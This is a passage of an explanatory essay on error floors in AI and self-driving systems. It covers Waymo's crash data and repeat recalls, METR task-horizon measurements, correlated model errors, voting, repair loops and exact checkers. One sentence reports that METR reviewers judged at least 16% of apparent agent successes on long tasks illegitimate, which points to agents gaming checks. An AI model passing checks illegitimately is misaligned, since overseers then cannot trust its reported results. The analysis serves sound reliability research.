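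Training a larger model could help decide between the Chinchilla and Farseer formulas. The 10-billion-parameter model in the table would need roughly 60 times the compute of Luo and colleagues' test runs and about four times as much code as their original collection. A large company could afford the compute. Over enough new text, no model's average loss can be below the true entropy, so a loss of 0.21 on the same private code, with the same tokeniser, would refute the Chinchilla formula's floor of 0.22. A loss of 0.24 would count against Farseer but would not prove that the floor is real, because a better model might still get below 0.22.

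## Whether corrections carry over to new cases: the evidence from self-driving cars

The time it takes to clear a long tail of failures depends on how many failure modes each repair removes, the most important number in the coupon-collector model. Waymo has the longest public record of driverless cars. Its crash statistics suggest that its cars' driving skill carries over well to new cities, but its recall reports describe cars that made the same kind of mistake again after a repair.

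### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number it would expect if people had driven the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the reductions it reported in March (Waymo, 2026), June (Waymo, 2026) and September. Each row includes all the miles in the row above it.

| Driverless miles | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries | Crashes with an airbag deployment | Crashes with any injury |
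|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive, according to Waymo's safety data page. It covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and excludes freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its own cars drive, because risk varies widely from place to place. Human drivers have about 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, compared with 2.0 in Phoenix.

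The rate counts each vehicle in a crash separately. If two people drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In most of Waymo's crashes, its mileage covers only its own car, so the per-driver rate is the fair comparison.

The apparent steady improvement in the serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. By June 2026 the reduction was 94.8%, or 55 crashes, which means Waymo's cars had 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The June report's figures, 94% and 47 crashes, work out to 3 against about 50. The first report gives only percentages, but its 92% at 170 million miles also fits 3 crashes. The percentage rose because the cars covered another 100 million miles without a fourth serious-injury crash.

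Going 100 million miles without a serious crash could easily be luck. At the crash rate of the first 170 million miles, the cars would be expected to have about 1.5 serious crashes in the next 100 million, with roughly a one in five chance of having none. With only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

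The any-injury figure is based on many more crashes. Subtracting the earlier report's numbers from the later one's gives a rough estimate for April to June 2026 alone.

| | To March 2026 | To June 2026 | April to June alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 220 million | 271 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes expected of human drivers | About 862 | 1,024 | About 162 |
| Waymo's injury crashes | About 155 | 183 | About 28 |
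| Reduction | 82% | 82% | About 83% |

Waymo rounded the earlier percentage, so its cars could have had from 23 to 33 injury crashes in the new miles, a reduction of between 80% and 85%. Chance adds more uncertainty than rounding, since a count of 28, the middle of that range, could easily have been 20 or 38. The reduction in the newest miles therefore looks much like the reduction in the older ones.

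The new miles were also easier. Human drivers would have had about 3.2 injury crashes per million miles on them, compared with 3.9 on the earlier ones. Waymo's own rate fell from about 0.70 to 0.55, which would look like an improvement in the software without the human benchmark. Part of the change may come from revisions to Waymo's method, but the company was also expanding into new areas, and a raw crash rate can fall just because the cars are driving on safer streets.

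### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a critic could say that Waymo has beaten a low standard. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The objection matters for comparing the cars with a careful driver, but including impaired and distracted drivers probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if they accounted for half of the expected injury crashes and drove no miles, Waymo's reduction would still be 64%.

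Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new and many human drivers' cars are not. A study of insurance claims across 25 million miles, which Waymo conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human drivers and 90% lower than those for people driving recent models.

Waymo also raises the human rate in the any-injury benchmark to account for crashes that were not reported to the police, which the US government estimates at 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The true share of unreported crashes may vary between cities. Waymo does not adjust the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks in this way, and those comparisons still favour its cars.

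Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. That can't explain the 82% reduction in airbag deployments, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

The main evidence comes from Waymo, which has a strong interest in the result. The company publishes the crash list, mileage and benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculation, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. A large arithmetic error is therefore unlikely. But Waymo pools the crashes of all its software versions, so no one can tell from the totals whether a particular update helped.

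### Crashes that other drivers cause

Even a perfect driver will sometimes get hit by someone else, so some of Waymo's remaining crashes may not be software errors. The breakdown by crash type supports this.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
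| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The benchmark counts both cars in a rear-end crash between two human drivers, so about half of the 169 expected cases, or 85, would be cars hit from behind. Waymo's total of 88 is about what we would expect if its cars almost never ran into anyone but other drivers ran into them as often as they run into each other. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so this is an inference from the totals.

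If those 88 crashes were unavoidable, Waymo could not reduce injury crashes by more than about 91%, however good its software became. This limit may be one reason the any-injury figure has stayed near 82%. The serious-injury figure has more room to improve, since rear-end crashes on city streets seldom cause severe injuries.

This error floor applies only under present traffic conditions, and better driving may lower it. A car can sometimes avoid a crash that another driver starts, for instance by braking earlier and less sharply. When Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with their software replacing the driver who had not started the crash, the software avoided 82% of the collisions. The floor would also fall if more of the cars behind were driverless.

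These crash figures don't directly measure whether repairs work on the failures that led to Waymo's recent recalls. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count, and the comparison excludes freeways.

### Stopped school buses and flooded roads

NHTSA opened its new inquiry into the school-bus violations on 6 November 2026. It is a recall query, which examines whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency will also try to determine what caused the later incidents.

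Most of the known incidents came after the repair, so it was incomplete, but it may still have lowered the rate of incidents per mile, because the fleet also drove much further after it. Waymo's cars covered very roughly 25 million miles between the faulty software release in August 2025 and the completed fix in November, and perhaps 190 million from then until the query opened. If 60% of the incidents happened after the fix, the rate over that whole later period was about 80% lower than before. But if those later incidents all happened by March, when Waymo says the citations stopped, they occurred over only about 50 million miles, and the rate fell by just 25%.

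The flood failure appeared in a city that Waymo had only recently entered. Quartz (2026) reported that on 20 April 2026 an empty driverless car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. The recall covered about 3,800 cars. In this case the software could detect the hazard, because NHTSA describes cars that slowed "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane" but did not stop.

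Waymo first tried to keep its cars away from floods by tightening its limits on driving in bad weather and updating its maps. According to NHTSA, it was still developing a full remedy in May. Restrictions on where and when a car drives can be quick and effective, but they shrink its operating domain and leave it no better at dealing with floods. If the failures then stop, that does not show whether a correction would have carried over to new cases.

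### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Five months later, its cars started driving into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

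On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 cars. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

In Chang and colleagues' terms, the June repair was a proactive one aimed at a whole group of failures. Waymo had traced the failures to two causes. The cars sometimes did not recognise a construction zone, and they sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. According to NHTSA, the update addressed both causes and also made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also enabled remote workers to do more to help a car that had entered one.

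Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the next recall report (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones, so the update did not eliminate these errors. The report's wording suggests that the update may have been meant partly to keep cars away from closures. If so, the new entries are weaker evidence of whether the cars had learned to recognise a closure.

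The three cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the same week, another Waymo car apparently tried to get past a California Highway Patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars' "recurring incursions" into active construction zones were an imminent hazard and had continued after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo soon stopped driving on freeways elsewhere in the country.

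On 19 November Waymo filed another recall for cars entering closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the size of the June recall. When cars entered closed lanes that autumn, they hit nothing and nobody was hurt. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy.

Counting cars probably exaggerates the number of separate failures. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three dates, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. Shared software also helps the correction loop, since a repair that works will work in every car.

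### Police hand signals

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November, but it is too early to know whether the failure will return.

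To a person, this failure resembles the one with the school buses, but the causes inside the software were apparently different. Rivers describes cars that failed to stay stopped for an officer, and the school-bus recall concerned cars that stopped correctly and then set off too soon. A person told to wait until the bus driver turned off the red lights might well also wait for a police officer who had stepped behind a van. But the car at the school bus calculated that it was in the way, whereas the car at the intersection lost sight of the person giving the instructions. Fixing the first problem would not obviously help with the second.

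A "class" of failures is hard to define because the same outcome can have several causes. To workers in a closed lane, cars driving into it are one class of failure. But the software has to read a ramp sign, interpret a row of cones and weigh the closure against other hazards, and each of these steps can fail separately. A repair can therefore carry over to every case with the same cause and still appear to have failed, because cars continue to enter closed lanes for other reasons.

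### Poor generalisation or a larger operating domain

The failures may have recurred because Waymo's repairs were too narrow, or the repairs may have worked where the cars already drove while new roads and conditions produced new failures. Waymo has expanded its service. It opened to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026, after starting with a limited group of riders in February. In July, Waymo said it was preparing to drive without specialists on board in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa.

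Expansion can raise the overall failure rate even when the cars are getting better everywhere. If a share s of the miles is on new roads,

overall failure rate = (1 − s) · rate on familiar roads + s · rate on new roads

The table gives an invented example, with failures per million miles.

| | Familiar roads | New roads | Share of miles on new roads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 20 | 5% | 1.95 |
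| Second year | 0.5 | 10 | 20% | 2.40 |

The cars became twice as reliable on both kinds of road, but the overall failure rate rose by 23% because they drove more on the harder kind. A company that keeps expanding onto harder roads could see a flat failure rate for years and wrongly conclude that it had reached an error floor. Bishop and Bloomfield's telephone exchange may have had this problem as it spread to new installations.

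How well a car does when it first arrives in a city shows how much of its earlier learning carries over. The more that carries over, the closer its early record should be to its current record elsewhere, and the further from its early record in its first city. Waymo reported in June that its cars in Atlanta had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over their first 5.4 million miles there. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 8.6 million miles in the city and had 7 injury crashes, 87% fewer than the 56 or so that human drivers would have had. That reduction is at least as good as the average for all five cities, although with so few crashes the true figure could be as low as 74%.

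This is the best evidence in the record that corrections carry over, and it favours Patel's view that entering a new city need not mean starting again. Waymo chooses its cities and decides when its cars are ready to drive there, so Atlanta was not a random test. But the evidence still shows that the cars did not need to learn from crashes in Atlanta to avoid common kinds of crash there.

Atlanta is also where the school-bus problem came to public attention. NHTSA opened its first inquiry after a video showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus there, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's cars there were therefore avoiding most injury crashes while breaking a rule that every new driver has to learn. Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle the difficult situations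 that people meet in a lifetime of driving. That is a good argument about situations that often cause crashes, such as another driver running a red light, but not about rare ones. A car could mishandle every closed freeway lane it met without changing the crash rate on city streets.

The larger operating domain explains some of the recalls better than others. It best explains the failures on flooded roads, because a car that had driven mainly in Phoenix and California would have had few chances to encounter deep flooding. Freeways were also new, so expansion explains why the first cars drove into closed lanes in April. It explains the November recall much less well, because by then Waymo had been driving on Bay Area freeways for about a year, its cars had made a similar mistake in the same region in May, and its engineers had designed a repair for that mistake. The November recall also covered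 only 16% more cars than the June recall.

This evidence is not conclusive, partly because Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage, which could have grown much faster than its fleet. Also, the June recall covered only the fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covered the newer sixth generation as well, so some of the autumn entries might involve a system for which the June repair was not designed. On the evidence so far, though, the repair for closed lanes probably failed to generalise. The school-bus record is too incomplete to support the same conclusion, especially as one of the later violations apparently came from a remote worker's wrong answer.

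Some of Waymo's repairs may have worked. Its earlier recalls concerned low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles, and a problem with towed vehicles, and none of its later recalls concerned those problems. This is weak evidence, because similar failures could have happened without leading to a recall. But recall records also draw more attention to repairs that failed, because a repair that works doesn't lead to another recall.

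### Cruise and Tesla

A rule that is usually right can cause a failure, as it did at Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over, as is sensible after most minor collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, so the change never had a long test on cars without drivers.

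NHTSA also opened a recall query into Tesla's Autopilot, four months after a December 2023 recall in which Tesla changed the software on about two million cars. It did so because cars that had received the change had crashed. But Autopilot relies on a human driver to supervise it, and the recall mainly added warnings and checks to keep drivers attentive. The later crashes are therefore better evidence of whether warnings change people's behaviour than of whether driving software can generalise from a correction.

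### What data would decide

The most useful missing figure is how often the cars met each situation. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be a far higher failure rate if the cars had met 50 closures than if they had met 50,000. For each version of the software, Waymo could report how many closures its cars met and how many they entered. It could do the same for stopped school buses. Because a car might fail to detect some closures, the company would also need to compare its logs with road authorities' records of lane closures.

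Looking at old and new roads separately would distinguish the two readings. If the repair works and expansion is bringing in new failures, cars should enter a much smaller share of closures on the freeways they already used, and most new entries should be on recently added roads. If the repair is too narrow, cars will keep entering closures on familiar freeways whenever the cones or signs look a little different.

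Engineers could also test this in simulation, without waiting for more failures. They could run the June software on the May closures, then on versions with the cones further apart, a sign missing or a lorry blocking the view. If the software handled the originals but failed on many of the altered versions, it would have learned those particular closures rather than closed lanes in general. People who had not worked on the repair would have to create the altered scenes, because engineers who knew the variations in advance could fix only those.

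## Whether unreliable steps can make a reliable system

Engineers who can't remove a model's errors can still build a system that uses the model many times. The system may be much less reliable than the model is on a single step, because mistakes accumulate, or much more reliable, because repeated attempts give it chances to catch a mistake. The outcome depends on how errors at different steps and attempts are related, and on whether any part of the system can detect a wrong answer.

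### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The task then succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To keep the same chance of success, a task ten times as long needs about a tenth of the error rate at each step, such as 0.1% instead of 1%.

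This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and are never corrected. If the same number of step errors all fell in one task out of every hundred, the other 99 would succeed. Agents can also notice their own mistakes. An agent that catches and fixes nine out of ten raises its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, and would then complete about 90% of 100-step tasks.

### Failure rates on long tasks

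The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents (models connected to tools that let them act over many steps). METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

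The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human task time. An agent with a 50% horizon of h would then succeed on a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/h)

so h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. This is compounding with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon.

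The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than Ord's rule predicts. In May 2026 METR put the best public models' 50% horizon at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The table compares Ord's rule with a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through both horizons.

| | Constant failure rate | Curve through both horizons |
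|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 10 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Success rate on a 48-hour task | 6% | 28% |

The second curve is more favorable for people who can tolerate failures on very long tasks and less favorable for those who need reliability on short ones. The 99% row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 12-hour figure is also uncertain (5 to 61 hours), so this comparison alone can't rule out a constant rate. But for the several models Metavert lists, the 80% horizons are all roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizons.

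Ord has since changed his mind. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord wrote in 2026 that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the curve doesn't show this either, because a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates would produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a 50% risk of failure each hour and the other half have a 2% risk. Agents succeed on 74% of one-hour tasks, 61% of two-hour tasks and 53% of three-hour tasks. The apparent risk is 26% in the first hour, 18% in the second and 12% in the third, although no task gets safer as it goes on.

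Tasks differ greatly in how reliably a model completes them. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six would succeed on fewer than 2% of tasks. Much of the failure that looks random is therefore a consistent inability to do particular tasks, which retrying won't fix.

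Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. If the two successes are more likely than the single one, the failure rate must rise during a task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data, using pairs of runs from different batches. It indicated a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in an older release and for three of five in a newer one, and a falling rate for none. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the test was inconclusive for all ten of the strongest models in the newer release.

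The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a similar assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the last result by one listed number and adds another. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b.

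The error rate of a step depends partly on the size of the job around it. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rate returned to about its level on short chains. Splitting a long job into short ones can therefore make each step more reliable, but only if something verifies the value passed from one piece to the next. The tasks were artificial sums, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large in real software work.

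### How far to trust the horizons

The horizons are rough estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks, few of which were long. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

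An extra minute of human time does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. By contrast, if the failure rate per minute were constant, a 30-minute task should carry 15 times the risk of a two-minute one.

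METR's newest results add much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a program can check success but did worse on tasks that need judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

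Everyday work seems harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons projected from METR's benchmark with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies don't measure task length the way METR does, so the exact ratios mean little, but METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

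### Voting and shared mistakes

Redundancy is the usual way to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Three voters who each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of one another, will produce a wrong majority only when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose all three voters share half of their errors, so they are wrong together on 5% of questions. On the rest, each voter errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps the individual error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong on about 5.8% of all questions.

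| Voters | Majority error, all errors independent | Majority error, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding voters removes the independent errors quickly and never touches the shared ones, so the shared errors are an error floor for voting.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A panel of the best models from different companies is therefore less independent than it appears.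 These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and open-ended answers leave more room to disagree, but agreement between two good models is still weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### What disagreement reveals and what it hides

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the most precise account of shared error in language models. They combine the predictions of several models into an ensemble, for instance by averaging their probabilities, and compare the ensemble's loss with the average loss of its members. The ensemble does at least as well as the average member, and they call the difference the spread. The reducible loss, meaning the loss above the irreducible part, then splits in two:

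average member's reducible loss = spread + ensemble's reducible loss

Disagreement among the members shows the spread but not the ensemble's own reducible loss, which includes every mistake that all the members make together.

In this example, the true probability that the answer to a question is "yes" is 80%, and we average the predictions of two models. The losses in the table are in nats.

| The models' probabilities for "yes" | Average reducible loss | Visible | Invisible |
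|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| 90% and 96% | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.090 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.044 | 0 | 0.044 |

When the two models err in opposite directions, their disagreement shows nearly all of the error, and averaging removes it. Disagreement misses most of the error when both models are overconfident, and all of it when they are identical.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts in several families of public models and in small models they trained themselves. To reduce the chance that the public models had seen the test text in training, they used web pages from August 2026. Both parts shrink as a power of model size N:

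visible part ∝ N^(−γ), invisible part ∝ N^(−α)

For the public models, γ was between 0.12 and 0.20 and α between 0.24 and 0.33, so the invisible part shrinks faster than the visible part as models grow. In the Qwen family, a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. If disagreement revealed 20% of the reducible loss at one size, it would reveal about 26% at ten times that size and 34% at a hundred times.

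That is encouraging for using disagreement as a warning, but large models also disagree less in absolute terms. Beyond a moderate amount, neither more training data nor more context changed the spread much. The spread shrank most slowly on the tokens hardest to predict, which may be why γ is so small.

Calculating the invisible part requires an estimate of the floor, E, which has all the uncertainty of scaling-law fits, whereas researchers can measure the spread without knowing E. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried assuming that the total reducible loss, rather than the invisible part alone, follows a power law. This assumption fitted equally well, but it implies that disagreement would eventually reveal more than 100% of the error, so at least one of the trends can't continue indefinitely.

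Their results also suggest that an ensemble is better than one larger model when its spread exceeds the improvement that the larger model would bring for the same resources. The spread shrinks more slowly with size than that improvement does, so their formulas imply that the ensemble must be better beyond some scale. Most of the ensembles they tested had not reached that scale, but some had on unusual material such as music notation, chess games and chemical formulas, where models disagree more.

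Diversity is expensive, though. A cheap way to make an ensemble is to train one model part of the way and then continue it in several copies, each seeing the remaining data in a different order. If the copies share a fraction s of their training, the share of the spread they lose is about

0.857 × s^0.445

Models that share half their training lose 63% of the spread, and those that share 90% lose about 82%. Freezing the shared model and training only small add-ons needs even less computation, but it cut the spread by a further factor of two to four. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding models for disagreeing, which made them disagree more but made each one worse, and the ensemble gained almost nothing.

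All of this concerns next-token prediction, so some of the disagreement will be about wording, and some shared errors may be harmless. But the kind of vote that takes the least compute in practice uses several samples from one trained model. Those samples all come from the same training, so voting can only average out the randomness in how the model picks its words.

### A million steps without an error

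Voting works far better when applied to each step instead of to the final answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used step-by-step voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The puzzle is to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A system that got each move right 99% of the time would have virtually no chance of finishing without a mistake.

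They gave each move to a fresh call to a small language model, which received only the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow. The system sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by a set number of votes, k. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were signs of a confused model. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

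1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

With p = 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per step to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle correctly. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes rises only slightly faster than the length of the puzzle.

The method relies on each step being so small that the model usually gets it right, on answers that can be compared exactly, and on the programmers knowing in advance how to divide up the task. If the steps were paragraphs of an essay, hardly any two votes would match. If the model were more likely to choose a particular wrong move than the right one, taking more votes would make that mistake more certain. Because the prompt contained the strategy, the experiment shows that a system can carry out a known procedure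 for a million steps, not that it can discover one. Debugging a program is much harder to divide up, because nobody knows the next step until the last one has finished.

### Repair loops that level off

Many systems check a draft and try again if it fails. Unlike the correction loop, which changes the system itself, this repair loop changes only the answer to one task. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to five attempts at short programming problems, showing them the error message after each failure. Every model improved, by 5 to 30 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark, and most of the gain came from the first two rounds of repair.

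The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 257 problems, 93 of which it failed at the first attempt.

| Repair round | Problems still failing | Repaired in this round | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 59 | 63% |
| 2 | 34 | 13 | 38% |
| 3 | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| 4 | 17 | 1 | 6% |

After the fourth round, 16 failures were left, whereas fewer than two would have been left if every round had repaired 63% of the remaining failures. The easy repairs happen first, and the remaining failures are mostly problems the model can't fix, just as GPT-5 always failed a third of METR's two-hour tasks. Faulty tests may also account for some of them. The type of error also matters, since models repaired about 77% of failures caused by undefined names but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer. An error message identifies the missing name but not a flaw in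 the logic.

Melone, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software*, found a similar limit on a more practical task, writing the instructions that install scientific software on supercomputers. On 308 packages, a model working alone wrote instructions that installed the software 20% of the time. With information from the software's files, examples from similar packages and a repair loop that used the installer's error messages, the success rate rose to just over 80%, still below one nine (90%). A successful installation also doesn't prove that the instructions are correct, since they might leave out an option that some users need.

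In both cases a program decided which drafts had failed, so the loop didn't retry drafts that passed. Without such a check, a loop can destroy correct answers. Let R be the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D the share of right answers that it breaks. Retrying a group of answers helps only if the share of them that are wrong exceeds

D / (R + D)

as Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, shows. The same expression gives the level at which an unguided loop stops improving. If a system retries every answer again and again, with R at 50% and D at 5%, its error rate settles at about 9%, however many rounds it runs.

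Hegde tested this with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. A detector flagged 540 answers as probably wrong, and 473 of them were. The model then retried all 540 with a diagnosis of the supposed error. It corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers (12.3%) but replaced 50 of the 67 right answers with wrong ones (74.6%), a net gain of eight. At these rates, retrying improves accuracy only if more than 85.9% of the flagged answers are wrong. The detector's figure was only slightly more, at 87.6%.

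Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have added only about 66 correct answers. Most failed attempts contained no useful work for the model to build on. In two thirds of the failures, every equation was true but the plan was wrong. For example, when asked how much money a woman makes by selling what is left of her 16 eggs after she eats three and bakes with four, the model began by multiplying 16 by 3. Current models are far better at both arithmetic and self-correction, so the repair rates won't apply to them, but the break-even formula will.

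### Exact checkers

An exact checker accepts an answer only if it is right, so a model's mistakes slow the system down but never reach its output. If a model solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts, 459 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, which the checker will identify. In Majumdar's terms, a checker can raise a task's ceiling because it supplies information that the model's input lacked.

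However, the checker has to be nearly perfect. Suppose it accepts all right answers but also 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. The harder the problem, the more the result depends on the checker, because a long search is as likely to find a flaw in the checker as a solution. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

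Mathematics has checkers that come close to the ideal. Lean is a programming language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. Suppose a model writes a million-line proof and makes a mistake in one line out of every 10,000. By the compounding formula, it has almost no chance of writing the whole proof without a mistake. That calculation no longer applies when Lean checks the proof, because the checker rejects a bad line regardless of how it was produced, and the model can then try another.

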